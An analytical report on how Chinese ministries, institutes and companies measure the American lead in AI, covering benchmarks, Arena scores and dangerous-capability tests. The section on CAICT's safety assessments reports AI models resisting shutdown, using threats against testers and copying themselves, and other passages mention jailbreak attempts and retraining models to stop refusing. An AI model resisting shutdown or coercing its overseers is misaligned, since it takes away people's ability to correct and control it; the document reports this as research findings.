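# How Chinese officials and analysts assess American AI progress

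## Who in China assesses American AI and what they can observe

The United States and China build most of the world's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies have led since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Chinese ministries' research institutes, university centres, AI companies and Party publications have written a good deal about the size of that lead. They focus on the capability gap, the difference between the best American and the best Chinese models, which they express either as a difference in test scores or as the number of months China is behind.

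Chinese assessments of American AI affect Chinese policy. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan writes that after ChatGPT appeared, an "alarming gap" with the United States led Chinese leaders to rethink how tightly they controlled technology companies. They also apparently gave the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries. The leadership never announced this, and Sheehan warns that parts of his account are informed speculation. Outside researchers can see only some of the assessments, because Chinese institutions publish some of their judgements and give others to the government in confidence.

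### The institutions and whom they answer to

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) observes American models more closely than any other official body because it tests them. China described it to the ITU (2025), the United Nations telecommunications agency, as a think tank and research institute directly under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT writes technical standards, certifies products and does much of the technical work for the ministry's part in AI regulation. It also runs Fangsheng, its own benchmark system for language models and agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models.

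The same ministry oversees the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). According to its profile on the business-networking site b2match, CCID has 18 research institutes, a software testing centre and more than 20 companies it owns or controls, so it is partly a ministry think tank and partly a business group. The Ministry of Science and Technology has its own institute, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC), which follows foreign research. That ministry gained importance in 2023, when the Party made it the office of a revived Central Science and Technology Commission. Sheehan now regards the ministry as the body that advises the top leadership on where AI is heading scientifically.

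Among the universities, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is the most open about its ties to the state. In *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays on AI in China and the United States, CISS states that it does commissioned research for the foreign, science and finance ministries. Since October 2019, it has also held 14 rounds of track-two dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington. Track-two dialogues are unofficial talks between scholars and former officials of two countries. One essay in the collection compares Chinese and American routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across most fields at or above human level.

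Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) opened in Shanghai in July 2025 with what it calls strong support from the municipal government. The university's president leads it, according to Fudan University's *Fudan Just Launched the Global AI Governance Hub* (2025). Renmin University in Beijing has the Chongyang Institute for Financial Studies, which writes on international politics as well as economics. Neither belongs to a ministry, but both are close to the state. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, finds that most Chinese think tanks are part of party and state organisations, that even private ones work under political supervision, and that their scholars often carry Beijing's messages to foreign audiences. The CISS collection came out a month after the two presidents had agreed to begin a government dialogue on AI, and four of its five essays argue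 for cooperation. Its comparisons deserve serious attention, but most of the essays also aim to promote that cooperation.

AI companies answer to their investors and to the regulators whose permission they need to operate. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent employ the people who know best what it takes to match an American model, and some of them discuss it in public. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) describes a conference that Tsinghua and Zhipu held in Beijing in January 2026, where founders and senior researchers from four of these companies spoke.

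State media mostly relay what others have found. For example, Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025) reported CAICT's figures for the year's progress in large models. Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, is more authoritative because officials use it to set out positions. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, has written about AI there. Some assessors publish nothing. Sheehan lists the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, among the bodies that test for cyber vulnerabilities, and any findings it has about American models are secret.

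### How a judgement reaches the leadership

In the simplest channel, a ministry commissions a study and reads the result. Internal reports reach more senior officials. Taotao Zhao's *Dig Deep and Reach Wide* (2022) reconstructs the process from interviews with six officials, nine scholars and three university administrators. A scholar, a company researcher or a Xinhua journalist writes a classified paper, normally of no more than 6,000 words, that describes a problem, proposes a remedy and names who should act. Local or central Party offices edit it. The Party's central General Office compiles the best material into restricted journals for the leaders, and a leader who wants something done writes an instruction, called a *pishi*, on the report. China's 25 national high-level think tanks send their papers straight to the General Office.

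According to *Does academic opinion matter?* in Melbourne Asia Review, universities filed 8,878 such reports in 2012 and 44,874 in 2021, and Party committees adopted a little under half. These totals cover every subject, and there is no public count for AI.

Zhao found that the Party expects franker argument in the reports and tolerates more criticism because they are secret. An internal paper on American AI may therefore be blunter than anything its author publishes, but it is not necessarily more accurate. Critics inside the system have long complained that ministries' institutes slant their reports towards their ministry's interests, which is a reason to be careful with reports from CAICT, CCID and ISTIC. Academics have less of a departmental interest, but they have a financial reason to write about what the leaders already worry about. Some research organisations pay up to 100,000 yuan,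 not far below an average academic's annual salary, for a report that earns an instruction from a member of the Politburo Standing Committee.

Leaders also hear from experts in person. On January 19, 2026, Premier Li Qiang invited nine people to comment on the draft government work report and five-year plan. Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier* lists Yu Xiaohui of CAICT and MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, among them, along with a choreographer and a badminton player. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek had attended an earlier such meeting, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, attended one in April. By then, according to Trivium China's *Li Qiang invites Moonshot AI to econ symposium* (2026), senior leaders had met almost every major Chinese model developer. The guests' advice remains unknown because the official accounts reduce their remarks to a few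 sentences of general approval. Xinhua's *China's premier chairs symposium on economic situation involving experts, entrepreneurs* (2026), on the July meeting, does not name the speakers. The nearest substitute for Yan's advice is an interview with the Global Times (2026), in which he called talent the industry's greatest barrier and said that China already had the other ingredients.

The highest-level briefings are Politburo study sessions, at which an expert lectures the Party's top two dozen or so leaders and Xi Jinping then speaks. The Politburo has devoted two sessions to AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. Scholars disagree about the purpose of these sessions. Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026) describes them as a way to gather expert input and align the Party's position, whereas the East Asian Institute (2020) in Singapore argued that under Xi they had become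 more for signalling policy than for learning. What is known about the preparation supports the second view. An anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk reports that Party staff work with the lecturer to fit the talk to the leader's priorities, that one professor prepared for more than three months, and that there can be three dress rehearsals. Such a carefully prepared lecture is unlikely to give the Politburo an unwelcome new estimate of the American lead.

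Outsiders cannot check either, because the Party does not publish the lectures. For 2025, they have Xinhua's summary of Xi's remarks, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In it, Xi calls on the country to "face disparities head-on", but he does not quantify them or mention the United States.

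Few of the people who make these assessments are disinterested, whichever channel they use. A contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* remarks that everyone with the technical knowledge to brief the government also has a stake in the AI race. It is harder to tell whether this leads them to overstate or understate the American lead. A founder has reason to emphasise the lead when seeking state help with computing power, but to play it down when addressing shareholders. MiniMax, for example, listed in Hong Kong ten days before Yan met the premier. CAICT has commercial ties too. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reports that it is planning a centre that would carry out AI ethics reviews and advise companies.

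### What an observer in China can see

Released models are the best evidence. American companies sell most of theirs through API access, which lets paying customers use a model over the internet. Customers can see the model's answers but not its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. The answers are enough for running benchmarks and for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The leading Chinese developers more often publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so Americans can examine many of China's best models more closely than Chinese researchers can examine America's.

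American developers also publish price lists, research articles and system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, tests and risks. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025年)* (2026), the academy's annual report on the AI industry, illustrates how an official institute uses such material. Besides CAICT's own tests, it draws on a Meta research article about agents that learn from their own experience, and on a Google manager's blog for the number of tokens, or word fragments, that Google's models process daily (42 trillion in October 2025). It cites Morgan Stanley's forecast that eleven large cloud companies would invest $445 billion in 2025. It also reports that xAI had installed 230,000 Nvidia chips at its Colossus data centre and planned 550,000 for the first phase of the next one, and it uses data from the American research group Epoch AI to project how fast the power of the largest data centres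 would grow. Apart from its own test results, CAICT's published account of American AI relies largely on what Americans have chosen to disclose, and almost all of that material is available to readers in any country.

Such figures can mislead even when they are accurate. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre, cites Stanford University's estimate that private AI investment in 2025 was about 23 times as large in the United States as in China. She adds that the estimate excludes Chinese government funds, so it does not measure the gap in total investment. Satellite images of data centres are also incomplete evidence, because they do not show which chips a building holds or how fully its owner uses them. ChinaTalk makes this point about Chinese sites, but it also applies to American sites whose owners have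 not announced these details.

The most important things Chinese analysts cannot observe are unreleased models, which developers use internally or share only with selected partners. JPMorganChase had tested one of these, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, when it was open only to selected organisations. But the bank's report, *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), relied on open sources and left out its non-public findings, so a Chinese analyst could learn from it that the bank knew more about Mythos, but not what those findings were. The bank also argues that neither government and none of the companies have an incentive to disclose their progress or constraints, so the true state of the competition is seldom visible until a release reveals it.

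Chinese analysts also see little of how American developers train their models. CAICT uses two Alibaba models to discuss how much training data developers use for each parameter. One used 18 trillion tokens for 32.5 billion parameters, a ratio of about 554, and a later one used 36 trillion tokens for about a trillion parameters, a ratio of 36. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate this ratio for GPT-5 without guessing, because the company has published neither number. Outsiders also see little of how American developers use their own models to write code and run experiments, which affects how soon the next model arrives.

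### Level, gap and trend

Chinese publications often conflate three questions: how good American models are, how far Chinese models trail them, and whether that gap is growing. CAICT found that the overall ability of leading language models rose by 30 per cent during 2025, but it counted GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro together with DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3, so the figure doesn't measure the gap between American and Chinese models or how it changed. Cai more carefully separates the size of the gap from its direction, saying that Chinese models still trail the best American ones but that the gap is narrowing.

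Even the last claim depends on whether the gap is measured in months or in benchmark points. Suppose the best Chinese model always matches the best American model from six months earlier. If American models gain 10 points a year on a benchmark, the gap is 5 points. If they start gaining 20 points a year, the gap grows to 10 points, though the delay is still six months. As scores approach the maximum, the gap in points shrinks, again with no change in the delay.

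Unreleased models complicate the count of months as well. Public comparisons set released models against released models, so they miss the time for which each side holds a model back:

true delay = public delay + American holding time − Chinese holding time

Suppose China's released models trail America's by six months, and American companies hold their best models for four months before release while Chinese companies hold theirs for one. The true delay is then nine months. If American companies become more cautious and hold their models for seven months, and nothing else changes, the public delay falls to three months while the true delay stays at nine. An observer in Beijing who can see only released models will report that China has halved the gap.

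## Tests of American models run in China

Several Chinese institutes test American models alongside Chinese ones through APIs, so China has some evidence about American AI that does not rely on American developers' claims. But the results depend heavily on the questions chosen and on which American models were commercially available at the time.

### Fangsheng

The most official of these tests is CAICT's Fangsheng, or FactTesting in English, now in version 3.0. It consists of a list of abilities to measure, scoring methods, question sets, and software that runs the tests. It covers language models, multimodal models (which handle images as well as text), agents (which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks), and AI systems that control robots. For language models, CAICT tracks basic abilities separately from reasoning.

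CAICT also sorts abilities by how well current models perform and how fast they are improving. Its January 2026 report rated basic reasoning and deep research (long investigations that draw on many sources) as strong and improving quickly. Planning was improving quickly from a low level. Models already followed instructions well and handled several languages, so progress there had slowed. They were still poor at learning on their own.

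CAICT runs the Fangsheng benchmark with the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. According to Baidu Tech Salon's *Release of the 'Fangsheng' Large Model Benchmark Results (Q1 2025)*, the alliance completed six rounds of testing between the start of 2024 and April 2025 and tested over 200 models, though far fewer results are public. The notice lists two of Baidu's own models as the winners for the first quarter of 2025, Wenxin 4.5 in basic abilities and Wenxin X1 in reasoning. It includes no scores and does not name the other entrants, so a reader cannot tell whether either model beat an American one.

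CAICT's annual report names four American models or families (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 and Claude 4.5) and five Chinese ones (DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3, Doubao-Seed-1.6, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM4.5) among those tested by December 2025. It reports that the models' overall ability as a group rose by 30 per cent during 2025, and their multimodal understanding by more than 50 per cent. CAICT does not explain how it compares scores across versions of the test, so the 30 per cent figure is better evidence of a large improvement than of its exact size.

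Two further charts in the report do separate Chinese from foreign models, tracking the leading language models in each group over time. One covers basic ability and the other reasoning. CAICT concludes that the Chinese leaders are about level with foreign ones in basic ability but clearly behind in reasoning, which it considers one of the main causes of the overall gap. It presents the comparison as an example of how regular testing can give policymakers a factual basis for industrial policy. The report's text does not give the size of the reasoning gap in points or months.

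Three months later, Stanford University's AI Index found that the overall gap had largely closed, as reported in Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Both findings could be right, because an overall ranking can hide a large difference in one ability. CAICT's finding is also hard to attribute to favouritism. The institute works closely with Chinese developers, who advertise their good results, but it reported that they were behind in the ability it treats as an important sign of how clever a model is.

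CAICT writes that most model tests still work like school examinations, and that researchers have only begun to test models in changing, realistic environments. It adds that some developers cheat on rankings, and that methods for detecting whether a model saw the questions during training are immature. China Telecom writes in *认知对齐·场景深耕·生态协同*, a paper on AI evaluation, that some of the world's standard benchmarks have ended up in the training data of major models, which then score well in tests and disappoint in use. This problem affects both American and Chinese models, and it distorts the measured gap between them only if one side's models have seen more of the questions.

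### CAICT's view of scaling and computing power

In the same report, CAICT says that scaling, or improving models by making them larger, is unlikely to bring a qualitative change in the short term. It points to three Chinese models that had reached about a trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Ant Group's Ling-1T. None of them produced a leap like that of o1, the model with which OpenAI introduced long step-by-step reasoning in 2024.

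This is weak evidence about scaling. OpenAI got o1's improvement from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and from letting the model compute for longer on each question. The three Chinese models show that a high parameter count alone does not produce such a leap, but not what happens when a developer also expands the reinforcement learning. CAICT's own account of training suggests that developers were heading in that direction. It describes a shift from an era of human data to an "era of experience", in which models learn from their own attempts at tasks. The three models also reveal little about what American companies will get from larger training runs on more chips.

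CAICT expects more from refinements to how models work. One of its examples is GPT-5's router, which decides whether a question needs slow reasoning or a quick answer. Another is Google's Gemini Diffusion, which predicts many tokens at once instead of one at a time and can write 10,000 in 12 seconds.

Even so, CAICT forecasts an enormous expansion of computing power. Over the next three years, it estimates, the electrical power of the world's largest AI clusters will grow about 4.2-fold a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3.1 to 5.3. Since 2019 it had doubled each year. If the rate stays constant, growth over three years is the annual factor cubed:

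| Annual growth | Calculation | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling, as since 2019 | 2 × 2 × 2 | 8-fold |
| Low end of CAICT's interval | 3.1 × 3.1 × 3.1 | about 30-fold |
| CAICT's central estimate | 4.2 × 4.2 × 4.2 | about 74-fold |
| High end of CAICT's interval | 5.3 × 5.3 × 5.3 | about 149-fold |

The high annual rate is only 1.7 times the low one, but after three years it leads to a cluster five times as large.

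If the largest cluster starts at one gigawatt, the scale CAICT gives for xAI's Colossus 2, the central estimate of 4.2-fold annual growth implies 74 gigawatts after three years. The largest plan CAICT mentions is OpenAI's, for 10 gigawatts of data centres. CAICT equates that with four to five million chips, so 74 gigawatts would power roughly 30 to 37 million. Even the low end of the interval would require a cluster three times the size of OpenAI's plan. CAICT calls energy a key bottleneck and cites Elon Musk's prediction that the United States would run short of generating capacity by the middle or end of 2026. Growth at this rate might last a year or so while companies finish projects already under way, but three years of it would take far more electricity than any project in CAICT's report provides for.

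CAICT's forecast of how fast the frontier of computing power will move matters for the capability gap because the leading clusters in its account are American. CAICT makes no matching forecast for China's largest clusters, so readers can't tell how far behind it expects China to be.

The forecast also seems inconsistent with the judgement that larger models will bring no qualitative change soon. Even if that judgement is right, American companies may not be wasting the large sums they spend, since developers also need chips for reinforcement learning and for serving customers, and CAICT names demand for the latter as one of the things driving investment.

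### CAICT's safety assessments

CAICT runs a separate programme, the AI Safety Benchmark, with more than 30 companies, universities and research institutes. The benchmark has over a million test items and more than 80 templates for attacks that try to make a model misbehave. It mainly covers social ethics, data security and content that crosses official red lines. One set of more than 15,000 items tests code-writing models in nine programming languages, using 13 attack methods.

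These assessments reveal almost nothing about American models. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, describes a CAICT test of 15 Chinese coding models, published in July 2025. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two of the 15 high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". For 2026 it invited Chinese companies to register their models, with testing in June and July and certificates afterwards. ChinAI adds that CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous. For instance, CAICT reported a 200 per cent rise in the rate at which attacks drew harmful content from one Chinese reasoning model, but did not name the model.

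CAICT relies mainly on experiments by others for evidence of how American models behave. Its annual report cites Palisade Research, an American group, which found that OpenAI's o3 resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 trials. It also cites safety tests in which Claude Opus 4 used threats to stop testers from shutting it down in 84 per cent of cases. The only Chinese experiment it cites on this subject is from Fudan University, where a team tested 32 Chinese and foreign models and found that 11 could copy themselves. CAICT does not say how many of the 11 were American.

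### Chinese-language rankings

SuperCLUE, a series of benchmarks in Chinese, regularly ranks American and Chinese models together. The anonymous blog post *2026 AI Large Language Model Providers* (2026) reports that the top four models in SuperCLUE's general ranking for May 2026 were all American (two Gemini models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8). The highest-ranked Chinese models were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. Seekool's *Chinese Visual Models Benchmark* (2026) reports, however, that models from ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot beat GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in several categories of SuperCLUE's February test of visual reasoning. Both accounts are second-hand, so the individual ranks are less certain than the broad pattern.

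Companies quote such rankings selectively. SenseTime announced that its SenseNova V6.5 Pro had come first in China in SuperCLUE's December 2025 test of image understanding, with 75.35 points over 20 kinds of task. The claim covers only Chinese models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, also tests Chinese and foreign models side by side on its FlagEval platform.

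A laboratory at the University of Hong Kong's business school has tested many of the same models on several kinds of problem, so its results show most clearly how much the choice of task matters. In August 2025 it ranked 36 American and Chinese models on reasoning in Chinese. The University of Hong Kong's *港大經管學院發佈中文語境下AI「最強大腦」評測* (2025) reports that ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro came first and GPT-5 second. The laboratory's head, Zhenhui Jiang, said that a model's reasoning is closely tied to its language and culture, which suggests that American models were at a disadvantage.

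Two months later the laboratory set harder problems, again in Chinese, and the ranking changed. *Evaluation of Olympiad Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, used questions at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. American models took the first six places, with GPT-5 scoring 48 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44. The best Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and StepFun's Step R1-V-Mini, scored 28. The gap was much smaller on problems that combined text with pictures. *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts* reported scores of 91 for GPT-5 and 85 for Doubao.

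All three tests were in Chinese, so language alone cannot explain why the order changed. Difficulty probably mattered more, which fits CAICT's finding that Chinese models match foreign ones in basic ability but trail in reasoning. Language may still have played some part, since a mathematical proof depends less on knowledge of Chinese than an everyday puzzle does. A tester would have to set the same questions in Chinese and in English to isolate the effect of language.

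GPT-5's score also depended on its settings. In the test with pictures, it scored 91 when set to reason at length but 85 in its automatic mode, which adjusts how long it reasons. That six-point gap is as large as its lead over Doubao. In August, Jiang and colleagues had tested GPT-5 in automatic mode but Doubao in reasoning mode, which may partly explain why Doubao came first.

*多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告（2026）* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory's newest test, which covers 28 models that interpret images. The test used original questions to prevent cheating and scored perception, reasoning, aesthetic judgement and safety. Foreign models were clearly better at logical reasoning, while Chinese ones did especially well at complying with safety requirements in Chinese settings. Such compliance is useful in a product sold in China, but it reveals little about how advanced a model is,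 so a ranking that gives it much weight will make the American lead look smaller.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

Other Chinese testers assess the harm American models could do. The most detailed published scores come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 models available by January 31, 2026, five of them American, for risks such as cyberattack, manipulation, deception and self-copying.

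Their test of cyberattack, PACEbench, puts a model in charge of a hacking agent and gives it 32 computer environments to break into. In 17 of them there is one machine with one known flaw. Seven more have several machines, some of which may be secure, so the agent usually has to find the weak ones first. In another five it must break into one machine to reach the next, and the last three have a working firewall. A model gets five attempts at each and succeeds by retrieving a hidden string of text. The overall score runs from 0 to 1. Single machines and firewalls each count for 20 per cent of it, and the other two groups for 30 per cent each. Liu and colleagues published scores for ten models:

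| Model | Developer | Single machines broken into, of 17 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic (US) | 10 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI (US) | 7 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | 6 | 0.190 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | ByteDance (China) | 6 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu (China) | 7 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google (US) | 8 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax (China) | 6 | 0.153 |
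| Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance (China) | 5 | 0.075 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot (China) | 4 | 0.063 |
| Grok-4 | xAI (US) | 1 | 0.012 |

The best American model scored about 75% higher than the best Chinese one, but the other American results were mixed. Gemini 3 Pro broke into more single machines than GPT-5.2 but did badly in tests with several machines, so it ranked below three Chinese models. Grok-4 came last. No model completed the longest chain of attacks.

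GPT-5.2's lead is also less secure than it appears in the table. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but in their scoring they credit Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 with doing so once. Without that credit, Claude's score falls to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's to about 0.21. They remain first and second, but GPT-5.2 is only about 0.02 ahead of Qwen3-Max.

Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, tracks models from 15 developers and gives each model a risk index that combines a score for dangerous abilities with a score for safeguards. Its summary of the third quarter of 2025, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, reports that the highest index for any model had risen over the previous year by 31 per cent for cyberattack, 38 per cent for biological risk, 17 per cent for chemical risk and 50 per cent for loss of human control.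 The GPT and Claude families had low indices throughout.

GPT and Claude's low risk indices reflect strong safeguards on very capable models. Concordia found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of two models that outperformed human experts in planning gene-cloning experiments, and that GPT-5 scored 71.5 in interpreting DNA and protein sequences, close to the experts' 79. GPT and Claude were also the only families that consistently scored above 80 when Concordia tried 31 ways of getting round models' safeguards.

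Those safeguards make the Shanghai results harder to interpret. A model that refuses to attack a computer scores zero, just like one that does not know how, so PACEbench may understate the ability of the American models that refuse most often. A tester with only API access can do little about this, but one with an open-weight model can retrain it until it stops refusing. Foreign evaluators, including American and British government institutes, can do this with many Chinese models. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) says those institutes jointly tested one such model for its cyber ability in July 2026.

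The tests by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia are not fully independent of each other. Concordia carried out the biological and chemical tests for the first version of the laboratory's study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Concordia describes itself as independent, but it also works with developers. Its staff and employees of Zhipu, now called Z.AI, together wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide to managing the risks of open-weight models. Nothing in the published results suggests that either tester favours Chinese companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory ranked two American models highest for ability, and Concordia gave American models its best marks for safeguards.

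### Models beyond the testers' reach

Most of the scores published in China describe models that American companies have since replaced. CAICT's annual report covers models available in December 2025, and by May 2026 SuperCLUE was ranking their successors. Testers also do not always choose the strongest model available. Shanghai AI Laboratory used Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic had released the more capable Opus 4.5 two months before the cut-off. CAICT lists only "Claude 4.5", a name that covers several models of different sizes. Chinese models trail American ones in hard reasoning on these tests, but the tests measure only the gap with released American models, because testers in China cannot include unreleased ones.

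Chinese institutes that have their own tests still turn to outside evaluators for the most recent progress. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for frontier risks that the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance published in February 2026. In November the institute helped to write the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), to which CAICT staff also contributed. To show how far frontier models had advanced, that publication used public benchmarks, material from DeepSeek and an Austrian laboratory, and data from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, but did not list Fangsheng among its sources.

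## How Chinese publications use foreign rankings and indices

Chinese writers take many of their figures on American AI from foreign sources, even when they are not ranking models. In *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, Qian and Liu (2025), of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, simulate how AI agents might raise economic output in China and the United States. For their starting point they use foreign figures for 2023: 109 American foundation models against 20 Chinese ones, and $67.2 billion of private AI investment against $7.8 billion. They also count 5,381 American data centres and about 449 Chinese ones. Their figures for computing power come from China's CAICT, which gives China 39 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States 31 per cent. China leads on that measure despite having far fewer data centres, perhaps because a count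 of data centres does not show how much computing power each one has.

From April to October 2026, Chinese publications cited the same foreign figure, reporting that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent.

### From Stanford to "running abreast"

The figure comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). It compares the March 2026 scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview on Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Claude had 1,503 points and Dola-Seed 1,464. The report concluded that the performance gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed". It also cited research suggesting that models rank high on Arena partly because they have been adapted to it. Developers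 may be able to swap model variants without a public record, and those with more Arena data can use it to improve their results.

Caixin published an article on the Index, with an AI-generated digest, within a day or so of its release. Fudan's AI governance centre then published a long summary, *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), and the state-run newspaper China Daily published an article by Cheng (2026), *Report affirms China's AI rise*. In August, Shen Yujing and Dong Jimeng (2026), two researchers at Renmin University's Chongyang Institute, used the 2.7 per cent figure in an English article for China Daily. Their institute then posted the article with a Chinese translation under the headline *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑* ("Gap between frontier models is only 2.7%! China and the US are already running abreast in AI").

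| Source | Names Arena | Dates the scores | Names the models | Gives the scores | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Yes | Yes | Both | Both | Gap "effectively closed" |
| Caixin (digest) | No | Yes | Both | American only | "Near parity" |
| Fudan University | Yes | Yes | Both | Neither | Gap "essentially closed" |
| Cheng | No | Yes | American developer only | Neither | End of a "long-assumed US lead" |
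| Shen and Dong | No | No | Neither | Neither | "Parallel technological progress" |

Shen and Dong change the meaning most. They call the 2.7 per cent a "comprehensive performance gap", although it comes from a single leaderboard of user votes, and they use the present tense for scores that were five months old. They keep one qualification, that the United States still has an edge in developing top models and produces more of them. They go on to call for the two countries to cooperate on AI, which is easier to argue for if neither is far ahead. Like Cheng, they leave out Stanford's warning about Arena.

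Fudan's summary handles the number more carefully. It describes a "measurement crisis", in which developers disclose less about their models and the best models score too close to the maximum on older benchmarks to be told apart. It also advises policymakers not to let single benchmark results replace a broader judgement. Yet it relies on Arena for its own statement that the two countries have reached comparable levels in frontier capabilities.

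The trend also received little attention. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 had 1,400 points on Arena and OpenAI's o1 had 1,405. By March 2026, when Stanford called the gap closed, the American lead had grown from 5 points to 39, almost eight times as large, though it had moved up and down in between. The Caixin digest gives both gaps as percentages (0.4 and 2.7), so its readers could notice the increase. Cheng mentions that R1 had "briefly matched" the best American system and then gives the 2.7 per cent figure, but doesn't mention that the lead had grown.

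### What 39 Arena points mean

Arena's scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. If *d* is the difference in points, the standard formula for such ratings gives:

share of decided votes for the higher-rated model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For a difference of 39 points, 10^(−39/400) is about 0.80, and 1 ÷ 1.80 is about 0.556. Claude should therefore win about 556 of every 1,000 comparisons in which users picked a winner, and Dola-Seed about 444.

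Stanford reached 2.7 per cent by dividing 39 by the Chinese score of 1,464. The result has no clear meaning because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's score, or subtract 1,000, without changing anything about the models or the votes:

| Scale | American score | Chinese score | Percentage "gap" | Users preferring the American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
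| As published | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | 55.6% |
| 1,000 points added | 2,503 | 2,464 | 1.6% | 55.6% |
| 1,000 points subtracted | 503 | 464 | 8.4% | 55.6% |

On its published scale, the Index puts the best closed model 49 points above the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5. It reports the gap as 3.3 per cent in one place and 3.4 per cent in another. The first figure is a percentage of the higher score and the second is a percentage of the lower score.

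Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. A gap of 300 points means that users prefer the stronger model about 85 per cent of the time. The preference rate for the top American model over the top Chinese one fell to 51 per cent in February 2025 and rose to 56 per cent in March 2026. Chinese models therefore caught up a great deal, but almost entirely before 2025.

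For everyday chatbot questions, 56 per cent is probably close enough to call the two countries level, since a user who switched from Claude to Dola-Seed would often not mind. But people who vote on short answers cannot easily tell which model would do better at a week of programming or a difficult proof.

IT Home's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's rankings, tells its Chinese readers that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and are not a test of absolute ability. In its table for mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,526 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 20th with 1,487. The gap was again 39 points. Stanford's method would now put it at 2.6 per cent, slightly narrower only because both scores have risen.

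The same digest covers Arena's ranking for building web pages, where the best American model had 1,838 points and the best Chinese one 1,687. That gap implies that users would prefer the American model about 70 per cent of the time. IT Home nevertheless singled out this ranking as a good one for China, because it had more Chinese models in the top 30 than any other ranking. That count measures how many Chinese companies are competitive, not how far the best Chinese model trails the best American one.

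### Bloomberg Intelligence's shrinking gap

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, has published a series of percentages that resemble Stanford's but measure something else. According to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, the US-China gap had averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, then fell to 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June. In China, Phoenix Tech's *中美AI性能差距缩至仅6% 彭博：美国技术领先可持续性存疑* (2026) reported the June figure on the same day as Bloomberg. In early October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3 per cent.

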